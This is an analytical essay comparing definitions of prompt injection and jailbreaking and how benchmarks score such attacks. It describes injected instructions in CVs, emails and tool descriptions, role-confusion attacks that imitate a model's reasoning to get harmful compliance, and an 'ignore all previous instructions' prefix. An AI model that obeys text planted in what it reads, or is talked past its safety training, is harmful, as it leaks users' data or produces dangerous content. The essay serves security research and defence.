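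| 2. Translation tool does another task | Injection | Neither | Injection | Direct injection, alias jailbreak |
| 3. System prompt revealed | Injection | Neither | Injection | Direct injection, alias jailbreak |
| 4. Email extracts data | Injection | Injection | Injection | Indirect injection |
| 5. Web page elicits forbidden content | Injection and jailbreak | Injection and jailbreak | Injection and jailbreak | Indirect injection |
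| 6. Optimised string | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Injection and jailbreak | Direct injection, alias jailbreak |

Case 4 is the only attack labelled solely as an injection in every column. Cases 1 and 6 have the same label in each column because none of the usages depends on how the attacker found the text. Both count as injections in the umbrella and synonym columns, where an attack need not displace anyone's instruction.

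Cases 2 and 3 have no name in the outsider column. The attacker is the user, which rules out injection, and the broken rule is the developer's, which rules out jailbreaking. Case 5 is an injection in every column, but it is not a jailbreak in the synonym column. The model produces the same forbidden text as in case 1, and the label differs only because the attack arrives through a web page.

"Prompt injection" therefore covers two of the six cases under the outsider usage, four under the override usage and all six under the others. This meets the first condition of the test for distortion, that rival definitions are in use.

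The synonym column also hides a disagreement over how to make the terms equivalent. The Skeleton Key post widens "jailbreak" to any malicious user input that tries to get round a model's intended behaviour, which would include making a translation tool write code (case 2). Elsewhere, Microsoft narrows "direct injection" to user input that tries to circumvent safety systems for a dangerous purpose. Writing code is not dangerous, so case 2 again has no name under that definition.

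Microsoft (2024) defines a jailbreak still more broadly, as any technique that can make a guardrail fail, for instance by getting the system to execute malicious instructions. Read literally, this definition includes case 4. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes indirect from direct injection by whether the attacker is the user. These posts concern different products and dangers. Each is clear enough by itself, but applying one post's definition to another causes confusion.

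Some researchers combine usages. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), about chatbots that look up documents, counts "role hijacking" as direct injection. It excludes other jailbreaks on the grounds that they are a weaker threat than indirect injection, because the attacker doesn't need to plant anything in external data. That is a reason to study indirect injection first, but it doesn't explain why one jailbreaking technique counts as injection and the rest don't. This definition would probably separate case 1, which can rely on role-play, from case 6, although all four usages keep them together.

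### A definition in symbols

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the first formal definition of prompt injection. It starts from the *target task*, the job that the user wants done, and the *injected task*, the job that the attacker wants done instead. The symbols are:

- *f* is the language model, and *f*(*p*) is its response to a prompt *p*.
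- *t* is the target task. It consists of an instruction *sᵗ* and data *xᵗ*.
- *e* is the injected task, which likewise has an instruction *sᵉ* and data *xᵉ*.
- ⊕ means joining two pieces of text end to end.
- *A* is the attacker's method. It takes the original data and the injected task and produces altered data, x̃ = *A*(*xᵗ*, *sᵉ*, *xᵉ*).

Liu and colleagues define a prompt injection attack as one that modifies *xᵗ* so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. The application then returns *f*(*sᵗ* ⊕ x̃), where x̃ is the modified *xᵗ*, instead of *f*(*sᵗ* ⊕ *xᵗ*).

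The worked example is a tool that screens job applicants. The instruction *sᵗ* asks whether the applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library, and requires a yes or a no. The data *xᵗ* is the text of the applicant's CV. If the applicant lacks the experience, the correct answer is "no". The applicant chooses an injected task in which *sᵉ* is an instruction to print something and *xᵉ* is the word "yes". The simplest method adds both to the end of the CV, so that x̃ = *xᵗ* ⊕ *sᵉ* ⊕ *xᵉ*. The model receives the recruiter's question, the CV and the applicant's instruction as one string. If it prints "yes" because of the applicant's instruction, it has done the injected task *e* instead of the recruiter's task *t*.

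Other methods put something between the CV and the instruction, such as a line break or a false statement that the first task is complete. These change only *A* in the formula. Liu and colleagues compared five such methods on ten models and seven tasks, and the one that combined the others worked best. The definition made the comparison possible because a tester who knows both tasks can check which one the application did, as long as the tasks have different answers. If the applicant really had the experience, "yes" would be correct either way, and the tester couldn't tell which task the application had done.

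The definition does not specify who modifies the data. Liu and colleagues separately assume that the attacker can alter only the data, which usually comes from outside, and that the instruction comes from the user or the application. This assumption follows the outsider usage. Without it, the definition also covers case 2, as in Goodside's translation example, where the user's sentence is the data. The definition cannot cover case 1, because the attacker's message is itself the instruction and there is no separate *xᵗ* to alter.

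The words "instead of" cause a different problem. In case 4, an assistant might summarise the inbox as its owner asked and also send private data to a stranger. On a strict reading, this is not an injection, because the assistant did both tasks. An attacker would presumably prefer this outcome, since the expected summary gives the owner no reason to look further.

The formula also covers only one prompt and one text response. It has no symbol for a tool call, although the harm in case 4 comes from the model sending something, not from what it writes to its owner. It also treats all injected tasks alike, whether a web page makes the model talk like a pirate or explain how to build a weapon, so it doesn't show that case 5 is also a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues wanted this generality, which suits a study of whether attacks work, but a study of how much damage they do would need more detail.

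### Overriding an instruction of higher rank

Damianakis and Psounis consider the authority of each part of the input, which Liu and colleagues leave out. In their taxonomy, PIAtlas, the attacker places a text *x* in the user's message *u* or in other data *d*, and the model produces a response *R*. A function called JUDGE returns a positive verdict if *R* achieves the attacker's objective *O* in violation of the policy in force. The attacker looks for the *x* most likely to produce a positive verdict.

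The policy includes both the rules in the system prompt *s* and the original intent of *u*. If an assistant writes the summary but also leaks the data, that counts as injection because its owner never intended the leak.

Damianakis and Psounis add an override condition, under which an attack counts as an injection only if there is an *s* or *u* for it to override, however the attacker words it. For example, a message telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions is not an injection if it is the first message in a conversation with a model that has no system prompt, because there are no earlier instructions to override. If the message produces forbidden content, it is only a jailbreak.

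To say what outranks what, they summarise documents from several companies in a table of trust levels, simplified here.

| Authority | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The provider's system prompt |
| High | The application developer's instructions |
| Medium | The user's message |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
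| None | Web pages, tool outputs, uploaded files, text quoted in a user's message |

In an injection, text from a lower level of authority overrides an instruction from any higher level except the top one. A jailbreak targets the top level. The web page in case 5 has no authority but overrides both the user's request and the maker's rules, so the attack is an injection and a jailbreak. These levels are a summary, not an agreed standard, and companies place the model's earlier replies at different levels.

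The levels leave some questions about channels open. When a victim unknowingly pastes a stranger's invisible text into a chat, as in the attack that started the dispute of early 2024, the text becomes part of *u*, so the formula classes it as a direct injection. But Damianakis and Psounis also describe direct injection as the work of an attacker who acts as the user, and here the user is the victim. The table would give the pasted text no authority if the model could recognise it as a quotation, but in practice nothing marks it as one, so the model processes it as part of the user's message.

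The override condition depends on facts an outsider often can't see. If a company trains its model not to draw living politicians and a user's message gets it to draw one, the attack is a jailbreak. If the company had put the rule in the system prompt instead, the same message with the same result would be an injection. The user may not know where the rule was, and the company can move it without telling anyone.

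The condition also needs interpretation when a system prompt exists but is irrelevant to the request. If the prompt asks only for a friendly tone, a user who obtains weapon instructions in a friendly tone hasn't overridden anything. The sensible reading is that the attack must break an instruction, not just that an instruction must be present.

Even Damianakis and Psounis apply their own definition roughly. They decided which attacks to include one dataset at a time, so they kept a collection in which 20 of 24 templates are jailbreaks aimed at safety training. They disclose this and suggest leaving the collection out where the distinction matters. With 8,663 labelled records, it can hardly affect their totals, but its inclusion shows how much checking a strict definition requires.

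The wording of an attack is little help in deciding whether to call it a jailbreak or an injection. PIAtlas sorts attacks by the aspect of the text they rely on, which can be the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily filters can read it, the reason given for complying, the imagined situation or the form demanded of the answer. Some of these techniques, such as giving the model a persona or forbidding it to refuse, come from research on jailbreaks. Yet of 75 templates that combine a persona with a demand about the form of the answer, 61 came from benchmarks for injection.

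This is also the main practical advantage of PIAtlas. Two people who disagree about whether case 1 is an injection can still agree that it uses a persona. They could probably label it consistently, since an AI labeller agreed closely with the first author on a sample of 300 records. But the first author helped design the scheme, and outsiders might read its rules differently.

### One mechanism for both

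Ye and colleagues argue that many injection and jailbreaking attacks work in the same way inside the model, which would make a sharp line between the two harder to defend. They propose that a model identifies who is speaking mostly by how a text sounds, so untrusted text that sounds like a trusted speaker gains that speaker's authority. They call this *role confusion*.

Ye and colleagues trained the classifiers behind the gardening test on identical passages of web text placed under each of five role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. Yet they also responded to style. In a test on four models, text written like a user's but labeled as a tool's still registered as 76% to 88% user text.

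They then tested whether this affects what models do. They took six models that almost never complied with a set of 313 harmful requests, and added to each request a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning. The models then complied about 60% of the time on average. When another model rewrote the passages to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewriting can change more than style, but the degree to which the models internally represented the added text as their own reasoning also fell, from an average of 79% to 29%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

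In the other experiment, an agent summarised web pages that contained an instruction to send a private file elsewhere. The instruction stayed the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the agent's internal state least resembled its response to a real user, and 70% of the time when the resemblance was greatest.

The first experiment resembles case 1, because a user obtains forbidden content. The second, which Ye and colleagues call agent hijacking, resembles case 4. Similar measurements predict success in both, so the two names may not reflect much difference inside the model. Ye and colleagues call both attacks prompt injection because low-ranking text takes on the authority of a higher role. When Willison praised the paper in June 2026, he called the first kind "some very concerning jailbreaks".

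The official ranks in Damianakis and Psounis's table give a model's working notes little or no authority. In the experiment with imitated reasoning, however, the models acted on text that resembled those notes even when they would have refused the same request from a user. A definition based on official ranks can therefore misidentify the level of authority that an attacker is trying to reach.

The theory does not cover every jailbreak. Ye and colleagues note that jailbreaking in chat is a broader category and that they studied only attacks that imitate a more privileged speaker. A user who persuades a model with a sad story, for example, is not imitating anyone. They took internal measurements from only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and leave open whether other families of attack work the same way. The evidence supports one mechanism for many injections and some jailbreaks.

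Tests of defences give some indirect support to the view that jailbreaks and injection exploit the same weakness. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, some designed against jailbreaks and others against injection. The same general search methods defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. This would be expected if both kinds of defence protected the same weak spot, but also if they were unrelated and poor.

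The distinction would be useful even if the attacks had a single cause, because attacks with the same cause can have different victims and need different remedies. In case 1 the user gets what they wanted and any harm falls on other people, while in case 4 the user loses private data. An application's developer can prevent that loss without fixing the model. Meta proposed a rule for this in October 2025, which Willison recommends with some reservations. It says that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted material, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things and communicate with the outside. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages but cannot send anything out might still obey the stranger in case 4, but it could not leak the data.

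The same rule does not prevent case 1. A chatbot with no tools and no private data already complies with the rule, and the user can still talk it into explaining how to make a weapon. Conversely, a filter that blocks explanations of weapons won't stop an assistant from forwarding last month's sales figures, because sales figures are not forbidden content.

Fixing role confusion would help against some attacks of both kinds. A model that always identified the speaker correctly could ignore the instruction in the stranger's email and distinguish imitated reasoning from its own. But in case 1 the model would correctly identify the user, who could still persuade it.

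The mechanism can operate without an attacker. In 2024 a developer used the documentation of Willison's software to demonstrate a chatbot that looks up its answers. When someone asked it the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil, because its search had found a passage in the release notes with an example of how to ask a model to be one. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. It would not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires malicious instructions, or the one in PIAtlas, which requires text by an attacker. A researcher trying to repair the model has good reason to study this incident alongside case 4, much more than a company's security team does.

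### Proposed replacements

Since people have failed to agree on what the old terms cover, some have proposed other ways to think about the attacks. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, suggest treating injection and jailbreaking as successive stages of one intrusion. A "kill chain" is a security term for the steps an attacker goes through, and "promptware" is their word for malicious software that consists of prompts. Their chain has seven stages:

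1. Initial access, in which the attacker's text enters the model's input. This is prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation, in which the text gets the model past a restriction. This is jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance, in which the model finds out what it has access to.
4. Persistence, for example by storing the instructions in the assistant's long-term memory.
5. Command and control, in which the attacker directs the compromised assistant from outside.
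6. Lateral movement to other applications or people.
7. The final action, such as stealing data or making a payment.

In this scheme all six cases begin with an injection, because the attacker's text enters the input in each. The attacker also needs a jailbreak if a restriction blocks the request. Brodt and colleagues point out that initial access may be enough when the model would ordinarily do what is asked. Forwarding an email is such a request, so case 4 may need no jailbreak. They also count bypassing restrictions in the system prompt as a jailbreak. If a developer has explicitly forbidden a translation tool to do other work, the user in case 2 has therefore committed both an injection and a jailbreak.

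"Injection" thus covers as much in Brodt and colleagues' scheme as in the umbrella usage, and "jailbreak" includes breaches of a developer's rules that Willison would call injection. Brodt and colleagues wanted to stop the two terms being used interchangeably, and their scheme does separate them. But readers who meet the terms elsewhere now have five usages to tell apart instead of four.

The later stages are more useful than the new names because they draw attention to what happens after an injection succeeds, when a defender can still intervene, for instance by preventing the assistant from writing to its own memory. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents to show that such multistage attacks exist. The abstract lists at least 21 that went through four or more stages and the introduction at least fifteen against products in use, and either number is enough to show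 this. They also found that attacks grew from about three stages to five over three years, though assistants gained memory and tools over the same period, which gave attackers more to do.

The scheme fits attacks by outsiders best. In case 1 the user is already allowed to use the chatbot and isn't breaking into anything, so most of the chain doesn't apply. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge stages and that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. They offer the chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification.

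OpenAI prefers to compare these attacks to fraud against people. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving something away, more than simple commands to ignore instructions. The comparison explains why a filter that looks for suspicious phrases will miss many attacks. It only partly fits what Ye and colleagues found about role confusion. Fraudsters often impersonate someone trusted, which is close to that finding, but they usually also need a believable story, while in the experiments a ridiculous story worked nearly as well as a believable one.

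The UK's National Cyber Security Centre objects to the comparison with SQL injection in the original name, prompt injection. In the centre's post of December 2025, David C calls the analogy dangerous because experienced security staff who think the two problems are the same will look for an equivalent of parameterised queries and may build a product on the assumption that one exists. David C also recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 because developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them, and warns that companies may now repeat this by adding language models to most of their applications.

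Brodt and colleagues also reject the analogy, but for a weaker reason. They argue that it understates the damage, since SQL injection usually stays within a database and prompt injection can affect everything an application can access. But David C notes that SQL injection can let an attacker steal an entire database or even run code on its server. The two attacks differ more clearly in how preventable they are than in how much harm they can do.

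*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a study of web security published nine months after David C's post, still describes prompt injection as a modern form of the classical injection flaws. This is a reasonable account of the cause. The study also mentions HouYi, an attack on language-model applications that was inspired by SQL injection, so the analogy has evidently helped attackers. It misleads mainly when someone uses it to choose a defence.

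David C suggests regarding the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can ever fully repair a language model. David C therefore recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and suggests that a model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too great.

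One of the post's suggestions, which came out of an exchange between Willison and a programmer named Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading an email from a stranger should be able to do only what the stranger could, which does not include searching the owner's inbox.

The idea of a deputy divides the six cases in much the same place as the override usage, and it gives a practical reason for the division. In case 4 the model can read private data that the stranger can't, in case 3 it can read a system prompt that the user can't, and in case 2 it can spend the developer's money on computing. In each of these cases the attacker uses the model's access to something that belongs to the application or its owner, and a developer can limit that access. In cases 1 and 6 there is no application and no owner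 other than the user, so the model gives the attacker no privileges beyond the user's, and reducing its privileges to that level would change nothing.

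## What benchmarks measure under each name

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests and a fixed scoring method, used to compare models or defences. The builder of a benchmark for attacks on language models must decide who attacks, through which channel, whose rule the model should follow, which test cases to include and how to judge the result. A definition of "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" usually settles the attacker, the channel and the rule, but it leaves open the test cases and the judging method, which can change a score just as much.

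### From a definition to a score

Three benchmarks from 2024 are still common reference points. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether attackers can get a model to do things it should refuse. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) test whether an agent obeys instructions that an outsider has planted in the material it reads.

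| Choice | HarmBench | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider | An outsider |
| Channel | User's message | A tool's output | A tool's output |
| Whose rule | Model makers' | The user's | The user's |
| Test cases | 510 harmful behaviours | 1,054 pairs of a user's request and an attacker's instruction | 629 such pairs |
| Judge | A trained classifier reads the answer | A program checks which tools the agent calls | A program checks the simulated accounts afterwards |
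| Attack succeeds if | The model does the forbidden thing or clearly tries to | The agent calls the harmful tool | The attacker's goal is met |

Mazeika and colleagues started from the rules. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and then wrote 510 behaviours by hand that most reasonable people would not want a public model to show. An attack method turns each behaviour into test cases, the model answers them, and the judge marks the answers. The attack success rate for one behaviour is

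ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, xᵢ is one of the N test cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For most behaviours the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for this purpose. A clear attempt at the behaviour counts as a 1, so that a model's skill doesn't affect its safety score. For example, if the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, the attack succeeds even if the model's code doesn't work.

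The result depends heavily on c. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. With older judges, which searched for set phrases, changing the length of the model's output could change the success rate by up to 30%. Researchers have since kept introducing new judges. *JailMeter* (2026) compares its own method with eight others, five from papers that proposed attacks and three from benchmarks. Those papers all use the term "jailbreak", but they score success differently.

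In a typical InjecAgent test, a user asks a health application for reviews of a dentist. One review contains an instruction to book an appointment, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to call the booking tool. When the attacker wants data, the attack succeeds only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it. Zhan and colleagues paired each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions to make the 1,054 cases. An agent based on GPT-4 failed 24% of them, and 47% when a line telling it to ignore all previous instructions came before the attacker's request. The success rate doesn't measure whether the user gets the reviews.

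Debenedetti and colleagues score the user's task as well. AgentDojo simulates email and calendars, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. After each test, a program checks whether money has moved or an email has gone out. It produces three figures:

- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- *utility under attack*, the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker;
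- *targeted attack success rate*, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

AgentDojo did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs of tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

A judge that checks only for forbidden content would miss many of these attacks. One AgentDojo attacker wants the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. Any user could ask for that, and the request is harmful only because it comes from someone other than the user.

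The two kinds of judge also score incompetent attempts in opposite ways. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often accept the attacker's task but fail to carry it out. AgentDojo counts such a failure as a failed attack, whereas HarmBench would count a clear but clumsy attempt as a successful one. A model that obeys everyone but can do very little would therefore look dangerous on HarmBench and fairly safe on AgentDojo.

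### One model, two verdicts

These figures are invented for illustration. A tester gives a model 400 jailbreak attempts, and it produces forbidden content in 12 of them. The tester then sets up the same model as an email assistant and runs 200 tests in which the user asks for a summary of the inbox, where a stranger has sent an email asking for the latest invoice. The model sends the invoice in 70 tests, and in 60 of those it also writes the summary. It writes the summary in 110 of the other 130 tests.

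| What the tester counts | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers to jailbreak attempts | 12 of 400 | 3% |
| Invoice sent to the stranger | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| Summary written and no invoice sent | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| Summary written, whatever else happened | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Invoice sent and no summary written | 10 of 200 | 5% |

The model looks safe on the jailbreak test and unsafe on the injection test. The last row applies the strict reading of Liu and colleagues' formal definition, in which the application does the attacker's task *instead of* the user's. This lowers the attack rate from 35% to 5%, even though the model sent out just as many invoices.

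Real models also rank differently from one benchmark to another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on InjecAgent, AgentDojo, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at a user's request, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. They found that the four rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They argue that refusing harmful requests and resisting injections are different abilities. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in their tools, simulated environments and judges, and any of these could change the rankings.

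Model rankings can change even when the attack, the judge and the name stay the same. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical text in AgentDojo either in a tool's output or in the description of what the tool is for. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 8.8% of cases with the text in the output and 74.6% with it in the description. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs among 13 models, 35 (45%) swapped order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the order on one test did little to predict the order on the other. However, a few models account for most of the change in absolute risk. For the median model, testing only the output understated the higher of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points.

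Both placements are indirect injection by most definitions. A buyer who insisted on a standard definition could still choose the wrong model if the benchmark planted its attacks in the wrong place.

The choice of judge had a smaller effect in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. Two judges scored the same kinds of attack. A program that looked for evidence such as altered files or requests to the attacker's server counted 15.4% as successful. A language model that read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions counted 19.6%. Success rates varied much more between the tested models, from 3.2% to 41.9% by the second judge.

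### An audit of what benchmarks cover

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examines what benchmarks leave untested. The researchers, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers from a database kept by Promptfoo. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack that works on a model already in use, excluding attacks that tamper with its training. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,521 groups of attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy of 507 types. The taxonomy includes 106 types that no paper in the collection mentions, which the researchers added from other security literature and their own reasoning.

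They then placed the types in a matrix. Its four rows are the attacker's possible targets, based on STRIDE, a standard list of threats in computer security. Its six columns are the defences an attack can get past. Obfuscation, for example, gets past filters that inspect the input, and indirect injection exploits a model's failure to tell outside data from instructions. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell and the benchmarks that cover it: H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo, with brackets for partial coverage.

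| Target | Instruction | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 78 (H) | 108 H | 125 H | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of system and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 I, A | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 I, A | 13 |
| Availability of the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four if the two partial cells are excluded. Three more jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add none. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, although Iyer and colleagues report that the three main benchmarks do not overlap.

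Coverage is 25% if every cell counts equally, but about 80% if cells are weighted by the number of attack types they contain, because the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507. Iyer and colleagues give both figures and prefer the lower one, since a threat may have few known attacks only because nobody has studied it. That is a fair reason not to rely on the 80%, but it doesn't make all cells equally important, since some contain no known attack.

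Case 5, in which a web page makes a model produce forbidden content, belongs in the top row under indirect injection. None of the six benchmarks tests it. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant instructions in outside material, but their attackers want actions or data. HarmBench's attackers want forbidden content, but they ask for it directly. The taxonomy also has no attack type in this cell. Iyer and colleagues attribute this to the two defences such an attack must get past, the separation of data from instructions and the safety training. They acknowledge that people have demonstrated such attacks. The taxonomy puts each type in a single cell, and an attack that combines two techniques can easily end up elsewhere, so the cell's count of zero reflects this sorting as much as what researchers have studied.

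Case 4, the email that extracts private data, raises a similar problem. It seems to belong in the third row under indirect injection, where the taxonomy again has no attack types. Yet Iyer and colleagues count that cell as covered, reasonably, because InjecAgent has 544 tests of data theft. The taxonomy presumably puts such thefts under control of tools. Classifying the benchmarks the same way would reduce the number of cells they cover from six to five.

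### How reliable the audit is

Iyer and colleagues had experts review 200 of Gemini's classifications. The experts accepted 92% (95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%), and only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong main category. Two experts also classified 115 attacks separately. They chose the same cell of the matrix for 86.1% of the attacks and the same one of the 507 types for 70.4%. Claude Opus 4.6, given the 200 attacks from the expert review, matched Gemini's row for 94.5% of them, its cell for 80.5% and its exact type for 63.0%.

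The rows are therefore more trustworthy than the individual types. The 92% also depends on how strict the reviewer is, because one of the two experts accepted 92% of the pipeline's classifications and the other accepted 72%. Much of that difference arose because the stricter expert preferred a more specific type within the same branch.

To check Gemini's extraction, an expert read 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to count. Gemini had found 76 of them (89.4%) and invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser known. These errors don't directly affect the coverage figure, because the researchers placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation. But the agreement figures cover only attacks, so they don't show whether a second person would have placed the benchmarks in the same cells.

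The collection of papers is also limited to English and weighted towards recent work, and Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including a paper. When Iyer and colleagues checked the references of an independent survey, they found only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers in their collection, though other papers in it described the techniques of the missing 18.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limit. Li and colleagues found 40 benchmarks for agent safety alone, and the audit covers two of them. Iyer and colleagues say their result applies to the six public benchmarks they examined, but they sometimes write as if no standardised test existed for the empty cells. AgentHarm, for instance, tests harmful actions that a user requests directly, so it seems to belong in the second row under instruction.

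### Twenty-nine names for one attack

The audit also found 29 names for GCG, the program from case 6 that searches for strings, across 376 papers. AutoDAN, another method of generating jailbreaks, had 11 names across 259 papers. Iyer and colleagues argue that duplicate names make old attacks look new and prevent readers from telling whether two papers study the same technique.

Abbreviations, full names and descriptions of the same program can all count as separate names, and a specialist would recognise many of them. The researchers had to write more than 50 sets of merging rules by hand, partly to stop a general term such as "gradient-based" from absorbing a particular attack. The need for those rules is better evidence of confusion than the number of names or the fall from 6,366 mentions to 2,521 groups, since 376 papers that all used "GCG" would also shrink to one group.

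Duplicate names can make a benchmark seem broader than it is. Three of the 18 attack methods in HarmBench are versions of GCG. Mazeika and colleagues label them clearly, and the versions differ enough to be worth testing separately. If another team gave three versions unrelated names, a reader might mistake them for independent attacks. This problem is separate from the dispute over "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", because everyone could agree on those terms and still use many names for GCG.

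### How far the imbalance depends on a definition

In the audit, 712 papers mention a jailbreaking attack and 192 mention prompt injection. These counts do not by themselves show that research has neglected injection, because a paper that mentions both is included in both totals, and a mention may be only a comparison with earlier work. The counts also depend on Iyer and colleagues' definition of prompt injection, which covers only instructions that arrive through external data and is close to the outsider usage. Injections that a user types are therefore classified under other names, many of them under jailbreaking.

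Their list of subcategories shows how many attack types might change category if the terms were defined differently. Jailbreaking includes 27 types of "instruction hijacking". The cited example is the HackAPrompt competition, where contestants tried to override a developer's prompt. Jailbreaking also includes 36 types of "unauthorized execution & agency abuse", and the example cited there is InjecAgent, a paper with "indirect prompt injections" in its title. Another seven types, which extract a system prompt, are under information disclosure, though the override usage would count them as injections.

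| How the attack types are sorted | Jailbreaking | Injection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the audit | 316 | 47 | 6.7 to 1 |
| After moving instruction hijacking | 289 | 74 | 3.9 to 1 |
| After also moving agency abuse | 253 | 110 | 2.3 to 1 |
| After also adding system prompt extraction | 253 | 117 | 2.2 to 1 |

The definition could therefore account for about two-thirds of the ratio. This is probably an upper limit, since the 36 types of agency abuse include getting a model to write malicious code, which is a jailbreak under the override usage. The same calculation isn't possible for the 712 and 192 papers, because the audit doesn't show how many papers would move with each type.

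Jailbreaking still ranks first after every change in the table. The matrix supports this, since it sorts attacks by target rather than by name, and 377 of the 507 types target safety training. But the matrix has no obvious row for case 2, in which a translation tool writes code, because nothing leaks, no tool runs, the service stays up and the code may be harmless. Someone who has to choose a row may well put such an attack with the jailbreaks.

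The age of the technology explains some of the remaining imbalance. A chatbot without tools or outside documents can face case 1 but not case 4, and most early models were like this. In the audit, the share of attack groups aimed at safety training fell from 92% in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while the share aimed at control of systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. The imbalance is reversed among benchmarks made for agents, where Li and colleagues count 13 in which the danger comes from the agent's environment and four in which the user asks for something harmful. Whether research appears to neglect injection therefore depends partly on whether one looks at all models or only at agents.

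### Vocabulary or ease of measurement

Half of the matrix's 18 uncovered cells, those in the bottom row or last column, are uncovered for reasons unrelated to terminology. They concern attacks on availability or on a model's internals. An attack on availability may waste the owner's money while leaving the answer correct. OverThink, one of the attacks that Iyer and colleagues cite, made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens without making their answers worse, so a judge who reads only the answers would miss it. A benchmark for such attacks has to record tokens, time or cost. Attacks on a model's internals often require access that companies don't give to outsiders. The audit attributes these gaps to missing metrics and infrastructure.

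Eight of the other nine cells involve more direct attempts to take over tools or extract information, and many of these are easy to score. For case 3, a script can search the output for the secret instructions, as Perez and Ribeiro's did in 2022. Vocabulary is therefore a more plausible cause here than difficulty of scoring. A jailbreak benchmark tests a model outside any particular application, and a benchmark that follows the outsider usage tests attacks by strangers. Neither benchmark covers a user who attacks an application, and the outsider usage likewise has no name for cases 2 and 3.

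But researchers had built some of these tests before the audit. Debenedetti and colleagues mention earlier benchmarks for "prompt stealing" and for simple forms of goal hijacking, none of which Iyer and colleagues included. So at least part of this apparent gap in the field comes from which six benchmarks Iyer and colleagues chose.

None of the six benchmarks tests case 5, the remaining cell. Ease of measurement doesn't explain this well, because a tester could put HarmBench's requests into AgentDojo's emails and use HarmBench's classifier to read the answers. The separation between the two lines of research may be the reason. Another possible reason is that a stranger gains little by showing weapon instructions to a user who didn't ask for them, whereas stolen data is worth money. The audit has no evidence that favors either explanation, and it didn't cover benchmark designers' reasons for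 choosing their attacks.

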